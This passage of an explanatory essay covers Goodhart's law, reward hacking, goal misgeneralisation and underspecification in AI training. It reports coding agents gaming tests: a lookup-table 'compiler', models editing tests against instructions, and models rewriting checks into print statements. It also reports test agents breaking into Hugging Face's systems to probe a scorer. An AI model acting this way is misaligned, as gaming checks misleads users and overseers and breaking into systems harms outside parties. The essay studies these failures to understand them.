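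Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the program's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias using its own national data. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and this reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

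### Code written for the tests

Programmers check software with tests, short pieces of code that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Developers also usually reward coding models for passing tests during training, according to Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which found that recent models still often search for the answer to a hard problem instead of working it out. Tests are a proxy for working software, but *TestJack* (2026) points out that a fixed set of tests covers only part of a task, so a program can pass them all and still lack something the user asked for.

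Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests and working software can come apart. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The agents could run these tests as often as they liked while they improved their code. The researchers kept a second set of tests hidden. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combined features in ways that the specification already required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure was the difference between the two pass rates:

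$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised the search for better code. The worst gaps were on large tasks, reaching 100 points where the reference solution had more than 25,000 lines of code, compared with at most 21 points where it had fewer than 10,000.

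OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it compared programs only by their scores on the visible tests.

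Zhao and colleagues discovered this by reading the code, but such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but some of it may reflect limited ability. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features is hard. The study involved no training, so it can't show how much of the behaviour comes from earlier rewards for passing tests. The researchers do cite *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which reports exploit rates of 0.6% before reinforcement learning and 13.9% after it, and this suggests that training contributes.

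An older study, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), measured cheating separately from lack of ability by altering tests so that they contradicted the task. In one example, the correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the task description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program that follows the description fails the altered tests, so a passing program shows that the model cheated.

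When one expected test result was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on bugs in real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others added a special case for the exact input being tested.

In another version of the software tasks, where tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers let it end the task by asking for human help, although this made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Part of GPT-5's cheating may have come from being told repeatedly to try again. Real projects rarely contain tests that are impossible to pass honestly, so these rates don't show how often coding assistants cheat in ordinary work.

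### Which fault was behind each case

The health-cost program is the clearest example of a faulty objective, rather than a wrongly learned rule or an ordinary malfunction. It predicted costs well, and more billing records would only have improved those predictions. Changing the target reduced the bias. The GPT-4o update is another example, because its mix of rewards apparently favoured flattery. The lookup-table compiler also had a faulty objective, although it guided a search through finished programs rather than training.

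The asthma rule is closer to a wrongly learned rule than to specification gaming. The deaths in the records were real, and the programs would have learned something different if the records had included enough asthmatics treated at home. Collecting such records would have meant withholding care from people who needed it. The case is borderline, though, because one could also argue that death under usual care is a poor proxy for the danger of going home.

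In the Nerdy setting, the model mentioned goblins because of a faulty objective, a reward that favoured mentions of creatures. The model also carried the habit into other settings, where that reward did not apply and the habit didn't belong. Removing the reward would not have been enough to stop it, because the fine-tuning data already contained the habit.

None of these cases was purely a malfunction, but limited ability probably contributed to the unfinished programs that Zhao and colleagues collected. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work once the tests required it. The gap for the compiler grew by 25 points, and better tests alone would probably not have closed it.

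## Why does pursuing a sensible measure lead to senseless behaviour?

Most of the measures in these cases were sensible to begin with. Sicker patients do cost more on average, and working software does pass its tests. The measures failed when a person or an algorithm searched for whatever scored highest. Such a search can go wrong in several ways, some far more damaging than others.

Imagine a school with 1,000 lesson plans for teaching fractions. It tries each plan with a different class, tests them all at the end of the week, and adopts the plan whose class gets the highest average score.

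### Picking the top score

A class's score depends partly on how much the plan taught and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe this situation with a simple model:

$$M = G + E$$

Suppose the measured score $M$ is the sum of true learning $G$ and error $E$, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An average plan then scores 0. The variances add, so $M$ has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

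Only half of this is learning. Because learning and luck vary equally from plan to plan, each accounts on average for half of any high score:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = 4.6] = \frac{1}{1+1} \times 4.6 = 2.3$$

If the school could have observed true learning, the best of the 1,000 plans would have given it 3.2, and trying fewer than 60 plans would have been enough to reach 2.3. The noisy test therefore wastes most of the school's effort, and the winning plan will look disappointing when another class tries it.

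The test does no harm, though, because the winning plan still teaches much more than an average one. Searching a million plans would raise the expected learning to about 3.4. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) is more pessimistic, arguing that even weakly optimising a measure makes missing the target more likely. In this example, the gap between score and learning grows with the number of plans, but learning also increases.

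Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Here, the correction halves every score, which gives the school a realistic forecast but leaves the same plan ranked first. The correction would change the choice only if some scores were noisier than others, for example because some classes were very small.

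### Errors that are occasionally enormous

The result depends heavily on the errors following a bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 scores contain typing errors that add anything from 10 to 1,000 points. The plan with the largest typing error then almost certainly gets the top score. Typing errors are unrelated to a plan's quality, so the winner's expected learning is about 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

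Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. When the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the goal, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the goal, the expected benefit of selecting on the measure falls to zero, but no lower, as the required score rises. When the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with a bell curve, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected benefit instead grows without bound.

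When teaching quality and error both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely combines good teaching with good luck, but when the error is heavy-tailed, one extreme error most likely explains the whole score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far does not help achieve the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies.

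Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained on human feedback. The reward in this training is a learned estimate, so it contains errors. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, hoping to keep the new model where the estimate is reliable. If the errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. A model could almost always behave as the original did, but very rarely write something that the estimate wrongly gives a huge reward. Its average reward would be very high and its drift very small, but it would be no more useful than the original.

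The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found none. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, although its scores for random text were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for texts with extreme scores and found little worth exploiting.

This is only partly reassuring, because the proof that light tails are safe assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption, which would explain why earlier work found that optimising a learned reward too hard makes a model's answers worse.

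An example they give in a footnote translates well to the school. Suppose the test measures very good and very bad plans exactly but is erratic for middling ones, whose true learning lies between −1 and 1. For these, the error has a standard deviation of 2. The test is unbiased for every kind of plan and has no heavy tail. If the school accepts all plans that score above 1, their average learning is 0.74. If it insists on a score above 3, the average falls to 0.34, because most plans with such high scores are middling ones that got lucky. Being stricter has made the choice worse. (The footnote gives 0 as the limit for ever higher scores. The limit is in fact 1, but with independent errors there would have been no limit.)

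### When the old relationship breaks down

In the examples so far, the school only chose among plans it already had. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other varieties of Goodhart's law, which matter when someone goes beyond familiar conditions, intervenes, or deals with people who respond to the measure.

**Extreme values.** Suppose the school notices that classes learn more when they do more practice questions, and starts judging lesson plans by the number of questions. Let the true learning from $q$ questions be $q - q^2/60$ points. The school has only seen lessons with up to ten questions, where the relationship is almost a straight line, with five questions giving 4.6 points and ten giving 8.3. But learning peaks at 30 questions, and a plan with 60 would still come top even though it would leave the pupils too exhausted to learn anything.

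Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. In this case the school's rule was too simple, and more observations would have corrected it. In other cases the relationship changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge starts reading too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as especially worrying because behaviour may change sharply with little or no warning.

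A measure can correlate with the desired outcome without causing it. Classes with tidy exercise books may learn more because careful pupils both write neatly and study hard. If the school makes everyone copy out their notes, the books become tidier without anyone learning more fractions, and tidiness no longer indicates how much a class has learned. The asthma rule learned from pneumonia records would have misled hospitals in a similar way.

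Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores are usually correlated. If a teacher trains pupils in general exam technique, they may do better on both tests, but the scores will probably be less closely correlated afterwards, because technique varies less between pupils. The teacher can then predict less about pupils' scores on the second test from their scores on the first. Further training of this kind may achieve little, though the pupils are not necessarily worse off.

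**People who respond to the measure.** If the school pays teachers a bonus for high scores, some will spend the week on last year's test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly invented story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes a similar scheme in French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

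Economists study such arrangements as principal–agent problems, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares these incentives to rewards for AI systems. A learning algorithm will also settle on whatever raises its reward, even though it has no intention of cheating, just as the tutor rewarded for engagement settled on encouragement.

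### What the measure leaves out

A perfectly accurate test can also cause harm if it covers only part of what the school values. Suppose the school has 30 hours to divide between skills on the test, such as calculating with fractions, and skills that are not on it, such as explaining one's reasoning. Both have diminishing returns, and the total value is

$$U = \sqrt{h_{\text{tested}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{untested}}}$$

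The school starts with 5 hours on tested skills and 25 on the rest, which is worth 2.24 + 5.00 = 7.24. Moving hours to tested skills raises the total at first, to 7.75 at 15 hours each. After that, each extra hour on tested skills takes more value from the rest than it adds to the tested part. With all 30 hours on tested skills, the total is only 5.48, although the tested part has risen throughout, from 2.24 to 5.48.

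In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a much more general result. In their model, people value $L$ features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the optimiser can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

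Their main theorem says that the damage can be as large as one likes, whichever features the proxy mentions and whatever algorithm does the optimising. It needs several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each feature, and the proxy always increases with each feature it mentions.
- All features compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- Nobody changes the proxy, and the optimiser pushes it as high as it can go.
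- Moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact.)
- At least one unmentioned feature can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

The last assumption fails in the school example because untested skills can't get fewer than zero hours, so the loss stops at 5.48. It could continue if the unmentioned feature were the pupils' attitude to mathematics, since boredom can turn into lasting dislike.

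The assumption that everything competes also may not always hold. Learning to explain their reasoning may help pupils calculate correctly, in which case a school that cared only about the test would still teach some explanation. Few real optimisers push a measure to its limit, too. The theorem shows how an incomplete proxy can become disastrous, but not that most do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work through the example of a recommender system for online content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, total value eventually falls below where it started. But in the model, a designer who regularly updates the proxy to cover the features that currently matter most can guarantee an improvement, provided that the optimiser moves slowly and doesn't waste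 resources. The school, for example, could stop at 15 hours each and rewrite the test.

### When a proxy can't be exploited

It would be useful to know which incomplete proxies are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a strict test. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

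$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A change of policy can improve the proxy while making the true result worse. If no change of policy can do this, the proxy is unhackable.

The researchers illustrate this with a robot that cleans rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to a tutoring program at the school. The program can teach any combination of fractions, decimals and percentages, and each topic is worth one point to the pupils. The table compares two incomplete tests.

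| Topics taught | True value | Score on a fractions test | Score on a fractions and decimals test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fractions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decimals | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Percentages | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fractions and decimals | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractions and percentages | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Decimals and percentages | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The fractions test is hackable because it ranks teaching fractions alone above teaching decimals and percentages, although the second policy is worth twice as much. The longer test omits percentages but is still unhackable, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it sometimes rates the two as equal.

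This safety disappears once the program may act at random. Suppose it always teaches percentages and teaches fractions nine times out of ten. Its true value is 1.9, and its expected score on the longer test is 0.9. Teaching only fractions is worth 1.0 and scores 1.0, so the worse policy now gets the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions with any probabilities), some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the program can adjust these frequencies freely, it can always do a little less of one activity and a little more of another. Outside the two exceptions, the proxy and the true reward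 weight the frequencies differently, so some such exchange raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The same holds among only those policies that earn close to the maximum reward, and among only those that choose actions almost without randomness. Both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

The theorem doesn't cover every restricted set of policies, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The eight policies in the table are such a set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on the extreme case of a set with just two policies, the best one by the proxy and a reference policy. This comparison can show that the proxy's best policy is no worse than the reference,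 but it doesn't cover the policies that training might pass through on the way.

A hackable proxy may also never cause trouble. The definition requires only that a bad switch between policies exists, not that training will find it. It also counts pairs of policies in which the better one is very unlikely to arise. Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but that this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve it.

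*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is therefore too restrictive, and proposes counting behaviour as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below some threshold. That seems closer to ordinary usage, since a school would not say that its test had failed if chasing the score reduced learning from 3.00 to 2.99. The theorem still shows that designers cannot make a reward safe for every possible policy merely by leaving out details.

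### Wrong rules from correct feedback

Everything up to this point involved a faulty measure. A system can also learn senseless behaviour from a measure that was right every time.

Suppose the school stops trying to test all its plans and instead trains a program to predict which ones work, using excellent records of how much each past class learned. By chance, nearly all the successful plans came from one gifted teacher, who printed them on blue paper. The program can predict success in these records from the paper's colour. If it does, it will recommend even a nonsensical plan if it is printed on blue paper. This is a shortcut, like the essay grader's reliance on length. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is a standard reference on the problem. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks trained to recognise objects may similarly rely on an image's background or texture,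 and this is hard to prevent when the training images share the same bias.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to move through mazes towards a yellow diagonal line. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the line, which both colour and shape identified. The researchers then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. It had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

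The training did not establish which of the two was correct, so the agent's choice was hardly irrational. But if the designers wanted lines, the agent was now competently collecting the wrong things. Langosco and colleagues therefore class this as goal misgeneralisation, although the wrong goal came from a shortcut.

Their best-known experiment used the video game CoinRun, in which the agent had to avoid enemies to reach a coin at the far right of each level. Only the coin earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies skilfully.

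The agent picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so it did not ignore the coin completely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. When *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level. The reward was the same in all these versions, so the variety of the training levels made the difference.

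Langosco and colleagues suggest that systems tend to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to recognise or occurs more often than the intended one. In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they became plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. A pupil who has learned to collect gold stars might similarly keep collecting them after the teacher stops exchanging them for prizes.

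### Why behaviour can change suddenly

A flawed measure can cause trouble suddenly. Suppose the school's tutoring program can raise test scores to 80% by teaching well, or to 95% by working out how the test's author positions the correct options. Working out only half of the pattern doesn't help, so as the program becomes more capable, its teaching and the scores at first improve together. Once it can work out the whole pattern, scores jump and learning drops sharply.

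In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found such jumps in simulations. They built nine flawed proxies for four tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes and compared the proxy reward with the true one. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks became more capable, and with four of these it fell suddenly.

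In one task, the network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journey times but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Cars on the main road no longer had to brake, and because they far outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed went up. But the average journey took longer, because the stopped cars never completed theirs.

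Training length and fineness of control mattered as well as size. In the video game, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In another traffic task, allowing finer control of the cars left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad. In most tasks, runs that scored well on the proxy tended to score well on the true reward too, but reward hacking still occurred. Only the motorway task had a negative correlation. Proxies very closely correlated with the true reward did not lead to hacking, but a moderate correlation gave little protection.

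The count of five out of nine isn't a general failure rate, because the researchers designed the flaws themselves and some of their true rewards are debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the medical risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares more about the bill than the risk. In one version of the video game, more capable agents did better by both measures.

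More recent work has found sudden changes in language models during a single training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. They let the models overwrite the tests but never suggested doing so. The models earned 0.5 points if their code compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests.

Both models went through the same three stages in each of five repeated runs. For about the first ten steps of training, they often rewrote the tests but still failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the new versions either. They then mostly attempted legitimate solutions until about step 25. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now they replaced the checks with commands that only printed a message, and this soon became their main strategy. Anyone who inspected the models at step 20 would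 have thought that the cheating had stopped.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to cheating because they got too little reward for solving problems honestly. When the researchers gave them easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still relapsed. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each training update made both models relapse sooner. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in models of this size. But few developers would let a model overwrite its own tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often such relapses happen in practice.

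Greater capability can therefore make exploitation either more or less likely. It allowed Pan and colleagues' larger networks to find exploits that the smaller ones missed, but Phi's greater success at honest solutions seems to have kept it from cheating on the easier problems. Similarly, among the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, weaker models had larger gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. The outcome seems to depend on whether a more capable system gains more from doing the task or from exploiting the measure.

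## Why can flawless training not be assumed?

Researchers can often correct a senseless behaviour once they understand it. Langosco and colleagues largely did so with CoinRun by moving the coin in a few of the training levels. But there are several separate reasons to doubt that enough care beforehand would leave nothing to correct. They don't all support the same conclusion, since a reason to expect a few silly exercises in a mathematics program is not enough to predict a disaster.

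### Conditions nobody thinks to state

A hand-written reward contains only the conditions its designers thought of, so it can leave out things a colleague would understand without being told, for example that flipping a brick over doesn't count as picking it up.

Developers had the same difficulty in the 1980s with expert systems, programs whose rules came from human specialists. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that these programs often failed in new situations. The specialists also relied on common sense without realising it, so they never put it into the rules. She quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." If he was right, asking the specialists to be more thorough would have helped only a little.

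In education, it is hard even to say what a complete list would have to achieve. Software engineers call it a failure when a product doesn't do what its specification requires. Pelánek and Effenberger avoid the word for learning software because learning is so hard to define formally that such software usually has no clear specification. The programmer of a tutor has no standard for checking its output comparable to the rules of arithmetic for a calculator.

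An omitted condition causes trouble only if training finds behaviour that violates it and still scores well. AlphaGo's designers could reward it simply for winning, because the rules of Go define a win completely.

Designers also don't have to list a condition if the system can learn it in some other way. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people consider rude, dangerous or pointless, so it can learn those rules without designers writing them down.

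The worry about unstated conditions is therefore strongest when designers write a reward by hand for an open-ended task and a powerful algorithm then searches for high scores. Macina and colleagues trained their mathematics tutors in a setting close to this. Even after penalising the tutors for giving away the solution, they had to close two more loopholes, both fairly harmless. It seems safe to expect omissions in a reward of this kind, but we can infer little from their number about how bad the worst one will be.

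### Fifty programs with the same score

Even if the objective is right and all the training data are correct, several different programs may fit the data equally well, and training may return any of them.

The agent that learned to follow yellow instead of diagonal lines shows how this can happen. Imagine a simplified version that rates each object by

$$\text{rating} = w_1 \times \text{shape} + w_2 \times \text{colour}$$

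Here shape is 1 for a diagonal line and 0 otherwise, and colour is 1 for yellow and 0 otherwise. Every target in training is a yellow diagonal line and should get a rating of 1, and everything else in the maze is neither yellow nor diagonal. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ therefore fit the training data perfectly. But a red diagonal line gets a rating of $w_1$, which could be 1, 0.5 or 0, and no amount of similar training data would determine which.

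D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. Developers usually test a program $f$ on fresh cases of the same kind as the training data, and look for a low average error:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

$X$ is a case, such as a photograph, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the program's answer. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different programs with about the same low $R$. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

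To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs, varying only the random numbers. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from a separate, very large collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on artificially damaged ones. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

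| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet copies would typically differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary photographs and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also almost useless for predicting how well it would do on damaged ones. BiT was much more accurate on average, but its copies still differed far more on pictures with altered contrast than on ordinary ones.

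The same thing happened with a program that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies were about equally accurate on photographs from the kinds of camera used in training, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar kind. Small samples vary more, and this test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard one, but the researchers' statistical check suggests that sample size does not explain the whole difference. A clinic with the unfamiliar camera might therefore get a better or worse program by chance.

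The harmful asthma rule had a different cause, because the hospital records themselves favoured it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case in which a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every accurate program trained on such pictures would tend to use the ink, so training more copies would not help.

With underspecification, some of the copies may behave sensibly, and developers who know what to test can choose one of these. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that choosing this way need not reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. Their experiments are good evidence that the usual tests can't guarantee sensible behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but weaker evidence for grave failures, because the copies mostly differed in how often they made familiar kinds of mistakes.

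### Feedback that is sometimes wrong

People and programs that judge a system's behaviour make mistakes, but some of these do little damage. Suppose a judge awards one point for success, and at random gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. If some behaviour succeeds with probability $p$, it earns on average

$$0.9p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

This still increases with $p$, so training still favours whatever succeeds more often, though it may need more attempts to do so.

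A mistake that favours one particular behaviour is worse. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an experiment in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the person watching. This person may have judged nearly every other attempt correctly, but training reinforced the one movement they reliably misjudged.

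How accurate a judge needs to be depends on how hard the task is. Let $p$ be the chance that honest work succeeds and $m$ the chance that the judge misses an attempt to cheat. If failed work and detected cheating both earn nothing, cheating earns more whenever

$$m > p$$

If a judge catches 95% of cheating ($m = 0.05$), cheating succeeds 5% of the time. Honest work is the better choice on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time, but not on tasks where it succeeds only 3% of the time. On an impossible task, cheating is the better choice unless the judge catches every attempt. Penalizing detected cheating would help, but it would also penalize honest work that the judge wrongly rejects.

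Tasks are sometimes impossible by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that nobody could have solved. The people who wrote the tasks had not intended this, but it is hard to establish in advance whether a weakness in a program can be exploited. METR judged that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

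Most programs simply fail when given an impossible task, so broken tasks alone can't explain the break-in. The agents must also have been capable and persistent enough to attack another company, and OpenAI had not isolated them well enough to stop them. The incident occurred during a test, so it doesn't show how the agents learned to cheat.

Rogero offers a partial explanation based on a talk by OpenAI staff. In earlier training, the company's models misused an internal system for over two months before anyone noticed, and he argues that this success reinforced the habit. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared these models with ones that never had the opportunity.

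Faulty feedback is the most direct way an ordinary oversight can cause serious harm, though only if the system is capable of it.

### The cost of removing every flaw

Some flaws remain because error-free learning software is very expensive, as Pelánek and Effenberger point out. With a limited budget, developers can make a small, thoroughly tested program, a broader one with more exercises and some defects, or something in between.

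The best choice depends on the size of the audience. A mathematics course in English may have enough users to pay for extensive testing, while a specialised course in a language with few speakers will not. Pelánek and Effenberger think the broader program is the more rational choice in many settings, provided its developers keep looking for defects.

Some simple arithmetic shows why perfection is so expensive. Suppose a course has 200 exercises, each with a 99% chance of being sound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the whole course is flawless is

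$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

To raise the chance of a flawless course to 90%, the developers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 exercises to about 1 in 1,900. Yet even at the original rate, the course would have only two flawed exercises on average, and many students would never notice them.

Suppose only ten of the exercises could do real harm, for example by teaching a false rule. If the developers check these more carefully and make each one 99.9% reliable, there is a 99% chance that all ten are sound. The cost argument is therefore a good reason to tolerate minor flaws, but it doesn't show that developers can't afford to prevent serious ones.

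This reasoning assumes that developers know which ten exercises matter, but they may not, because many defects appear only in one part of a program or for one group of students. It can also be hard to tell which flaws are minor. Pelánek and Effenberger cite research on recommender systems in which a single nonsensical suggestion could make people distrust the system even though all the others were perfect.

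### The objection from common sense

Mitchell's history of expert systems supports the worry about unstated conditions, but she rejects the most alarming conclusion people draw from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources because its only goal is to make paper clips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined one that is told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to eliminate people.

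In her opening speech at a public debate on AI risk, Mitchell criticised the idea that a machine could be inventive enough to defeat humanity and yet lack basic common sense. She called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would also understand why they had asked it to fix the climate. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, an online essay that replies to her, quotes the speech.

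Mitchell's evidence comes mainly from psychology and neuroscience. In humans, reasoning seems closely connected to emotions, social life and a commonsense understanding of the world. She knows of nothing in either field to suggest that "pure rationality" can exist without them.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the separation for granted. But evidence about human minds can't establish how all machines must work, and Mitchell says only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. Her paper also describes many machines that excel at a narrow task without understanding it. She would presumably reply, correctly, that such machines lack general intelligence. But then her objection applies only to machines that surpass people at everything, and gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour from an automated tutor or a coding agent.

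Early language programs fit her description of narrow skill well. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) reports that two systems scored slightly higher than people on a reading test in 2018. When researchers added a confusing but irrelevant sentence to each passage, the systems did much worse, while people ignored it. The linguist Christopher Potts gave the example of a system that can identify Father Christmas as Santa Claus, but might fail to do so if the passage adds that he is not the Easter Bunny.

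Today's models would probably handle that sentence easily. Mitchell's objection is more relevant now than it was in 2021 because models understand ordinary language better, and a model that can explain what a request means should at least be less likely to misread it.

There are also practical reasons for optimism. Many flaws can be repaired. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the problem. Narrow tasks can often be specified well, as with Atkinson's reward for German words that students still knew later. A program also doesn't have to be flawless to be useful. Pelánek and Effenberger note that avoiding every pitfall is difficult for any teacher, human or artificial, so the fair comparison is with the teaching students would otherwise get.

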